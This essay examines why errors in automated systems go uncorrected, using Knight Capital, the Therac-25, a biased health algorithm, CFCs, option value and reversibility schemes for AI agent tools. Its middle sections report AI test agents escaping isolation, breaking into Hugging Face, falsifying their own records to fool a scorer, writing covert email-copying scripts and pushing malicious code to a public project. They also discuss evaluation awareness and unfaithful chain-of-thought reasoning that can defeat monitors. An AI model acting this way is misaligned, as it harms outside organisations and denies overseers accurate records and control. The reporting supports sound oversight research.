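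The server, and later others, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The SEC said that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

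Knight had warnings. From 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block an order.

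Diagnosis was the slow step, and the technology team looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left Power Peg on those servers too, so all seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, because the trouble had started on its first day in use, and removing it might have done little harm if the system had been switched off.

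Knight could have disconnected the system, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so. Response time includes diagnosis if people have to diagnose a problem before they act, but if they can safely stop the system first, they can take as long as they like to diagnose it afterwards.

### Automatic pauses and rate limits

An automatic pause, which exchanges often call a circuit breaker, stops a system when some measurement crosses a threshold. It removes human reaction time from the inequality, at least for the first response. A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time, so harm grows more slowly from the start. The fund's selling program would have had a rate limit if its users had set a minimum time for the sale. For Knight, a simple automatic stop would probably have been enough. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account's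 $2 million limit would have taken effect in about a second if it had blocked further orders automatically.

The best-known evidence that pauses work is the five-second pause in E-Mini trading. CME Group (2010) cited it when urging regulators to require something similar in other markets. The timing is striking, but this is one event, we can't know what prices would have done without the pause, and CME Group was recommending its own product. Five seconds is too short for people to diagnose a problem, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by interrupting the cycle of trading among the high-frequency traders and allowing buy orders to arrive.

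After the crash, the exchanges began a trial that paused trading in a single share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. By October 2010 the trial had paused trading in about a dozen shares. Berman called it successful, but he also said that it had shown what needed improving, and that price limits of this kind treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. A dozen pauses on mostly ordinary days are weak evidence of how the system would cope in a crash. The new rules proved inadequate to protect investors in the crash of 24 August 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of their holdings.

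There is also an objection in principle, which is that a brake has its own specification, and its designer can get that wrong too. A 10% price move is a proxy for something having gone wrong, just as trading volume was a proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It didn't help that day, partly because it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had.

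The flash crash is an even better example. Each trading firm's automatic pause worked as intended and probably protected that firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone else needed. Berman compared this to a stadium, where everyone can see the game if all the spectators sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. The pause in the E-Mini applied to every trader in that contract at once, while the firms' pauses took effect at different times and under different rules. The firms' pauses left the market open while the traders who normally kept it working dropped out.

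Still, a brake is usually much easier to specify than the goal of the system it stops. Knight could set a $2 million limit on one account without knowing what its customers wanted. A mistake in the brake may also do little harm. If the E-Mini had paused for no good reason, traders would have lost five seconds. This argument depends on the system being safe when stopped. Turning off Knight's order system would have annoyed its customers, but stopping is itself harmful when a market loses most of its buyers or an aircraft loses its engines.

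### How long AI agents run between checks

The same inequality applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running commands or using websites. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent's speed matters together with the interval between checks, which here is how long the agent works before a person looks at what it has done. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds and is checked every half hour can take 180 actions on a mistaken instruction before its user has a chance to notice. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the user still checks every half hour, the number rises to 1,800.

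Usage records can show how often people interrupt an agent but not how often they check on it, because a user who watches every step and never objects leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. The length of task an agent can complete is also a poor measure of supervision, since people may watch a capable agent closely or leave a poor one alone all night. The possible harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent left unsupervised for thirty minutes may produce only a bad draft if it is writing a report, but with access to a company's payments it could do as much damage in that time as Knight's servers did. A spending cap or a block on deleting files would work like the limit Knight failed to enforce, and would take effect whether or not the user was watching.

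## Opacity: errors found too late

A slow process can do as much damage as a fast one if nobody knows about it. A pipe that drips 0.1 litres an hour under a bedroom floor takes nearly 14 months to release 1,000 litres. The family could mend it at any point in that time, but first they have to notice the leak and find where it comes from, and opacity can delay both steps.

A leak in a heating pipe can go undetected in three ways. The water may soak into the joists under the carpet, where nobody sees the damage. It may leave a brown stain on the ceiling below, and the family blames the rain and pays a roofer. Or the family may suspect the pipe and call a plumber in August, who finds the joint dry because it leaks only when the heating is on. The plumber says the pipe is sound, so the family stops looking.

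### Harm that nobody sees

Many US health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that affected millions of patients. The program did what its makers had specified, which was to predict which patients would cost the most. This was the wrong goal, because the health systems wanted to find the sickest patients.

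Black patients in the US have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. Because the program used cost as a proxy for illness, it gave Black patients lower risk scores. The proxy looks reasonable, since sick people usually need more care.

The researchers compared about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. They had each patient's score and medical records, which showed how ill the patient was. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the score that automatically flagged a patient for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions.

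Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. They then worked with the manufacturer to change what the program predicted. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%. This test used existing records, so it shows that the new target ranked patients more fairly, but not that anyone's health improved.

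This system was not fast, and people could have changed its target at any time. They had little reason to, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it against its own goal would have found it accurate. Patients couldn't easily complain, because someone who never gets a call from the hospital doesn't know that the call was due. Somebody found the error only by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness.

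### Harm that nobody can explain

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients that we know of. The cause was faulty software, not a wrong goal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) shows how long people can see an injury without finding its cause.

In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red parallel stripes on her hip. The hospital staff suspected the slotted trays used in her radiation treatment, but they had already thrown the trays away. They ruled out her chemotherapy, and they X-rayed her heating pad but found that its wires didn't match the stripes. They wrote to the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which replied with two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury. AECL added that there had apparently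 been no similar injuries, although it had dealt with an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, a few months earlier. The staff settled on "cause unknown" and reconsidered the machine only after a second overdose at the same hospital about a year later.

In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose far below the one prescribed. The hospital had nothing that explained the message. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she resumed treatment. She couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was supposed to get 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.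 A doctor suspected an electric shock. The patient died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the message, and an independent firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, went through the operator's keystrokes with her and found that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as she did after long practice. An AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. After a quick edit, one part of the software used the corrected setting while another kept the old one.

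Each overdose was over before anyone could have reacted, so a correction could protect only later patients. The two overdoses at Tyler were three weeks apart, which left plenty of time to switch off the machine. The hospital did so after the first overdose, but tests found nothing wrong, so it put the machine back into use without knowing the cause.

The Therac-20, an older model, had the same bug, but there it only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner explain that separate hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Those circuits protected patients before anyone had found the bug, which is a strong argument for safeguards that work even when the fault is unknown.

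### The Hugging Face incident

Diagnosis is harder still when two organisations each hold only part of the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring whether its models could solve difficult hacking problems, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The test score was a proxy for that skill, and the agents pursued the score by other means.

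The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

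The dates below come from OpenAI, which published a technical report in August, and Hugging Face, which published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) when it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

| Date, 2026 | Agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees both | |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to an internal service | Staff trace an alert to the test and let it run | |
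| 4–7 July | Overload the service, causing an outage | Staff take it offline, repair it and resume testing | |
| 8 July | Regain internet access | | |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | | Detects the intrusion during the week of 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Discloses the attack; has reported it to law enforcement |
| 19 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert leads staff to begin stopping the tests | |
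| 20 July | | Finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | Confirms that stolen credentials match |
| 21 July | | Makes its role public | |

Hugging Face noticed the harm within days. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours rather than the usual days. But it could establish only what the attacker had done. OpenAI had records showing that its agents were misbehaving, but it didn't know that they had harmed Hugging Face. The companies connected their investigations when both recognised the same stolen credentials, nine days after the break-in began.

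Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes early signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, its responders correctly traced the alert to a test but didn't see what the test could lead to, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen agents using it in May. This is close to the ataxia that Wiener described, since OpenAI could stop the test at any time but the people in charge lacked the information they needed to know that they should.

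Shutting everything down took time even after 20 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Explaining the behaviour takes longer. The Decoder reports that METR, the research group that employs Wijk and Cotra, says a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. Some explanations remain tentative. Hindustan Times reports that in November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

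Commentators disagree about what such incidents imply for more capable systems, as The Indian Express describes, but the delays happened whoever is right.

### An hour to stop, three days to notice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month and stopped it much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

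AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so these agents had not escaped. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour, then spent the following hours and days working out what had happened. It acted with only a partial diagnosis, whereas OpenAI's responders in June had let the test continue.

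The hour doesn't include the time AISI took to notice the unsanctioned actions, which had begun on 25 July, so the full response took about three days. AISI found them through general security monitoring because it had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The maintainer did more to prevent the worst outcome than the quick shutdown did.

### When behaviour under test misleads

The Therac-25 worked properly when AECL's engineers tested it because they typed slowly. An AI model could also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. People would then be reassured by test results that don't show how the system acts in use, and they might not check it again until it had done some harm.

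In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising artificial scenarios. They reported in the model's system card (a developer's account of its tests) that misbehaviour rose in some of those scenarios. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But suppressing internal activity can disturb other things too, so it is hard to say how much.

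The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned about their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer the scorer required. Many kept working on the attack for days because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer, though it did not. Some looked for ways to alter their own records before the scorer read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, but investigators relied on the same records.

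Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed their targets were fictional. If they did, they may have done things they would have avoided if they had known real people were involved. Their behaviour would then be a poor guide to what the same models do in ordinary use, but the maintainer faced the same malicious code whatever the agents believed.

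OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise computer systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. The July test may therefore greatly overstate how often customers would see such behaviour. It was still a fair guide to how the models behaved inside OpenAI, where they ran without those protections.

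### How readable the reasoning remains

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have another model read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning was often frank. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others decided that taking part would be wrong. Wijk and colleagues could use this reasoning to work out why agents had joined, though they were unsure what parts of some passages meant. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much text.

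OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a result from live use, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they had not done on 27 June. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limits how long the agents can keep running while staff diagnose the problem.

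Chain-of-thought monitoring also assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computation directly, gives reason to doubt this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved arithmetic problems. On an easy problem, it carried out the steps it wrote down. On a harder one, for which the user had suggested an answer, it worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that appeared to lead to it. Someone reading only the text could have believed that the model had followed its written steps in both cases.

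These were short problems for a small model, and a long attack is a different sort of task. An agent that has to plan over several days and coordinate with others probably needs to write down much of its plan, which gives a monitor a better chance of catching it. That advantage could shrink if models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out, or if training against suspicious reasoning teaches them to leave it out. AISI interviewed 25 experts for a May report on the loss of oversight. According to the Eurasia Review opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, AISI expects current methods of overseeing AI to weaken unless people take effective steps to preserve them.

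## Irreversible effects

A couple asks a gardener to let more light into their kitchen, and he cuts down the old oak outside the window. The kitchen is brighter, so he has met the goal they gave him, but they loved that tree. They notice the same evening and know at once what went wrong and that their instruction caused it, but they can't complete the last step of the correction loop, which is repair.

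How bad the couple's position is depends on what they would accept as repair. Nobody can revive that particular tree. If any large oak would do, a specialist firm could transplant one, perhaps for more than they can afford. If they only want the house to have an oak again one day, they can plant an acorn and wait 150 years.

### Impossible, too expensive or too slow

People call all three situations irreversible, but different things could change them. No amount of money or time overcomes a physical impossibility. Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on who pays, so a loss that is irreversible for the couple may be reversible for a rich neighbour, and a cheaper method of moving trees could make it reversible for everyone. Whether a slow recovery counts as irreversible depends on how long the affected party can wait.

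Scientists often don't make clear what they mean by "irreversible". In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found 91 articles that relied on one or both concepts, and only about a quarter gave a definition. Some used "irreversible" for permanent changes, such as extinction. Others used it for changes that could reverse, but not within a period that matters to people. Two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that took 5,000 years to regrow would be irreversible on all of these horizons except the 10,000-year one.

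Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers whether each is only descriptive or also involves a value judgement. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) shows why some value judgement is needed. Every loss is irreversible in one sense, he writes, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never get the afternoon back to work in. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but wisdom teeth don't need a special policy to protect them. Sunstein concludes that an irreversible change calls for special precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter. He also suggests that reversibility is often a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask what a reversal would cost than whether it is possible.

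US courts apply a similar test before they grant a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from doing something until a case is decided. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must be serious. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore what was there before, or if the available remedy isn't enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough.

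Some losses can't be measured in money. Sunstein argues that when people mourn an extinct species, they mean that they have lost something unique, which they never valued in the way they value money. This need not make the species infinitely valuable, since people do accept some risk to things they can't replace. But a payment, however large, compensates for the loss without repairing it, as with the £200 in "The Monkey's Paw".

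An irreversible effect is therefore not the same as an unrecoverable error. The couple can't get their oak back, but their error is containable because they can bear the loss and the gardener will do no more damage once they have spoken to him. Conversely, damage that any builder could reverse may be unrecoverable for a family without insurance.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a real case in which all three obstacles matter. Many early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. Engineers wanted a replacement that was non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable. CFCs met that specification and worked as intended for decades in refrigerators and spray cans. The specification covered how the gas should behave in a kitchen but not what it would do high in the atmosphere.

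CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe indoors but also lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction releases the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. This thins the ozone layer, which shields life on the surface from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

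CFCs are a case of goal misspecification only in a loose sense, because a gas doesn't pursue anything and the engineers had no reason at the time to think about ozone. But as with the recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, getting more of what the makers specified harmed something they had left out.

Chemists worked out the danger in the 1970s, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Nobody could realistically have collected the gas already in the air, because filtering the whole atmosphere would have been far too expensive. But sunlight continually makes new ozone from oxygen, so the layer can recover as the chlorine declines, and it is now doing so.

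Recovery takes decades because the gas is stable and breaks down slowly. If the molecules of a gas last 50 years on average and all emissions stop today, half the gas will remain in 35 years and a tenth in 115 years. The harm can therefore continue for most of a lifetime after people have acted. The error was containable for humanity, though its effects were very long-lasting, but it was unrecoverable for anyone who developed a fatal skin cancer because of the extra radiation.

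The ozone layer could recover only because the gas that damaged it declines by itself once people stop adding more, whereas a released organism that breeds may not decline after people stop releasing it.

### The value of keeping an option open

If an action might have irreversible effects, it can be worth paying to find out more before taking it. Suppose an action pays a firm 10 with probability 0.95 and costs it 100 otherwise. For a cost of 1, the firm can wait to learn which outcome it would get, and then do nothing if it would lose money.

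| Choice | Good case (95%) | Bad case (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, then decide | +9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Act now, and undo it for 5 if it goes wrong | +10 | −5 | 9.25 |

Acting now is worth 4.5 on average, but waiting is worth 5 more because it removes a 5% chance of losing 100. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to 5 to wait. Economists call this option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves room to act on later information.

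The last row shows why reversibility can make caution unnecessary. If the firm can undo a mistake for less than 20, it does better by acting at once and fixing the occasional error. But the undo has to be reliable. If it works only four times in five, and the firm loses the full 100 when it fails, acting now is worth 8.3 and waiting is better again.

The calculation also assumes that the firm can survive a loss of 100. If it can't, the average is misleading, because a bankrupt firm can't take any more actions. A firm that took 20 such actions without checking would have a 64% chance of at least one bad outcome.

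Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, and another economist, Claude Henry, published a similar one the same year. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein recounts it, was a virgin redwood forest that officials could preserve or open to logging. Officials can still allow logging later if they preserve the forest now, but they can't get the forest back once it is logged. If they don't yet know how much each use is worth, they should reduce the expected benefit of logging to reflect the options it would remove.

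Fisher later set out three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect that this uncertainty will shrink with time, and at least one choice that people can't reverse. Without the second condition, the firm would learn nothing by waiting. It would pay 1 and then face the same bet as before, for an expected value of 3.5.

### When waiting is also irreversible

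The usual objection to this advice is that delay can close off options too. Sunstein discusses climate change, where the same argument has led people to opposite conclusions. The judge Richard Posner favoured early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, comparing them to buying an option because they would make it cheaper to slow or stop warming later if it turned out to be serious. He stressed that the gases accumulate, so the amount in the air can keep rising even as annual emissions fall. But a power company that replaces its plant to reduce emissions can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Because of such sunk costs, some economists have concluded that uncertainty favours less investment for now.

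Sunstein points out that cutting one irreversible risk can raise another, as when a country replaces coal with nuclear power. In his words, decision-makers are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He thinks the likely losses from warming justify the sunk costs of preventing it, but he reaches that conclusion by comparing the two, since the idea of option value doesn't settle the matter.

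The firm's decision can change in the same way. Suppose a competitor is moving into the market, so the action will pay less later. If the later payoff is below about 5.8, the firm should act immediately, even though it can't undo a mistake. A surgeon may have to perform an irreversible operation on a bleeding patient before the test results arrive, because waiting could cause death, which is also irreversible.

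So option value is a reason to compare which future options each choice, including inaction, would rule out. Pausing an AI agent that is drafting a report does almost no harm, but pausing one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave doctors without those records.

### Learning when some mistakes are final

The firm could pay 1 to learn the truth without acting, but a system that learns by trial and error has to act to learn. It tries something, sees the result and does more of whatever worked. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn this way because it could always start another game.

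A trap state is a state from which no later action leads back to an acceptable one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by choosing, and by then it can't change the outcome. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result in this case.

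Most formal guarantees about learning avoid this problem by assumption. They measure *regret*, the difference between what the learner earns and what some reference strategy would have earned, and show that regret per step falls towards zero. This allows the learner to make any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions has an error rate of 1%, and if that rate keeps falling, it succeeds by this measure. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of leading to a trap, the learner has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a trap across all 100.

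Theorists rule out traps with several kinds of assumption. Some reset the learner to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to judge the learner only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, because every action available there is equally bad and it can do no better. All of these may be reasonable in a simulator or a game, but Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

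### Asking a mentor

One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to let the agent get information without trying things itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent with a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The paper uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to something much larger.

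Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's goal is to make the product of these probabilities as large as possible:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs, so good steps can offset a bad one. If payoffs are multiplied instead, a single zero makes the whole product zero, and small risks build up: an agent with a 99% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor, to fall towards zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, asking the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions.

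The agent's basis for deciding when to ask is an assumption called *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × (distance between x and x′), where L is a constant.

Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The agent must therefore either keep asking constantly or accept the danger.

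The paper also shows when the agent can do better. The agent must know a class of strategies that contains the mentor's, and that class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen. Specifically, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, which are two standard measures of complexity. If only the VC dimension is finite, the environment must also be unable to pick out the exact situations most likely to fool the agent. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of asking the mentor for help both fall to zero. The agent never needs to see how risky its own actions were, which makes the result more realistic, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was.

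Avoiding catastrophe is a limited goal, because an agent can often achieve it by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent that is never reset can come to do almost as well per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even in a world with infinitely many possible states. Two earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The new algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

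The guarantee is far from practical. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10. This bound covers the worst case, so an agent might learn much faster in practice.

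The mentor also has to be good, because the proofs compare the agent only with the mentor. An agent whose mentor takes foolish risks may learn to take them too. And the mentor has to answer before the agent acts. A person can do this for a surgical robot that pauses when it meets something strange, but not for a program that makes thousands of trades in 14 seconds.

Local generalisation can fail when the dangerous difference is missing from what the agent observes. On the Therac-25, a prescription the operator had edited quickly looked the same on the screen as one edited slowly, but only the quick edit led to an overdose. An agent that saw just the final prescription would have judged the two cases identical and seen no reason to ask. The algorithm is also assumed to ask whenever its rule requires it. A system that did better on its own goal by not asking would pose a different problem,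 which belongs with interference.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also discourage an agent from closing off options. One proposal, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to fetch a box loses points, even if its designer never mentioned vases, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list this among the precedents for their work on reversible actions, along with agents that learn to reset themselves and so avoid states they can't reliably leave.

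These methods reduce the number of things a designer must remember to protect, but the designer must still specify what matters. Frying an egg also rules out every later state in which that egg is whole. If the penalty counts all lost states equally, the robot won't fry the egg. If it counts some more than others, somebody has to choose the weights and may choose the wrong ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot ran into a similar difficulty when it had to leave every omitted attribute unchanged.

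### What an AI agent can undo

AI agents now change files, send messages and make bookings, so what they can undo has become a practical question. Suppose an online shop wants a healthy database server and, as a proxy for that, tells an agent to get the server below 80% full. The agent deletes the largest table, which holds the customers' orders, and reports that it has finished.

If the shop made a backup at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the table at 3 p.m., the staff can restore every order except those placed in the 13 hours between. They might rebuild some of the missing orders from payment records. If nobody notices until the next day and the staff then restore the entire database, they will also erase any changes customers have made to their accounts in the meantime. The harm from the same deletion can therefore range from minor to severe, depending on what the shop saved and how soon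 somebody notices.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four types. Some leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again. For some, the agent can only compensate, as when it cancels a ticket and pays a fee. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of something. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes their mind halfway through a task, the agent can't unsend an email it has already sent, however well it plans.

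This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that a more capable model won't solve the problem. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or changing the order of work so that irreversible steps come last. An email program that holds each message for a minute before sending it does both. Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring a task by the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. That seems a poor measure of danger, since an agent with nine safe tools and one dangerous one might mostly use the dangerous one.

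Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is more detailed. They define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. They applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

| Class | Can people recover? | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools with this draft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | Act | 333 |
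| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable substitute at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
| R3 | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | 115 |

Exact restoration in class R1 is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or whoever it acts for already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

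The labels are drafts, and the evidence that they are right is weak. AI tools helped write and audit them. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, but for 139 of those he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels. He rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft did and six as easier. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft put in R1, but he placed only two tools in that class. This might mean that the draft labels understate how hard the tools are to reverse, or that the AI's proposals overstate it. The paper treats the disagreement as a sign that the rules need clarifying and makes no claim about accuracy.

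The paper's experiments on actual recovery are more convincing, although they are small. In one, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

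In another test, the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that records versions of software, worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of any unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, so a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" for closing a tab would be wrong for some users. These tests support the paper's main point, that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

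### The price of checking first

Asking for approval before every risky action has a drawback, as the firm in the earlier example found. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing customer service and office tasks. The gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without interruption. A person who receives that many requests may start approving them without reading them, and the gate would then provide very little protection.

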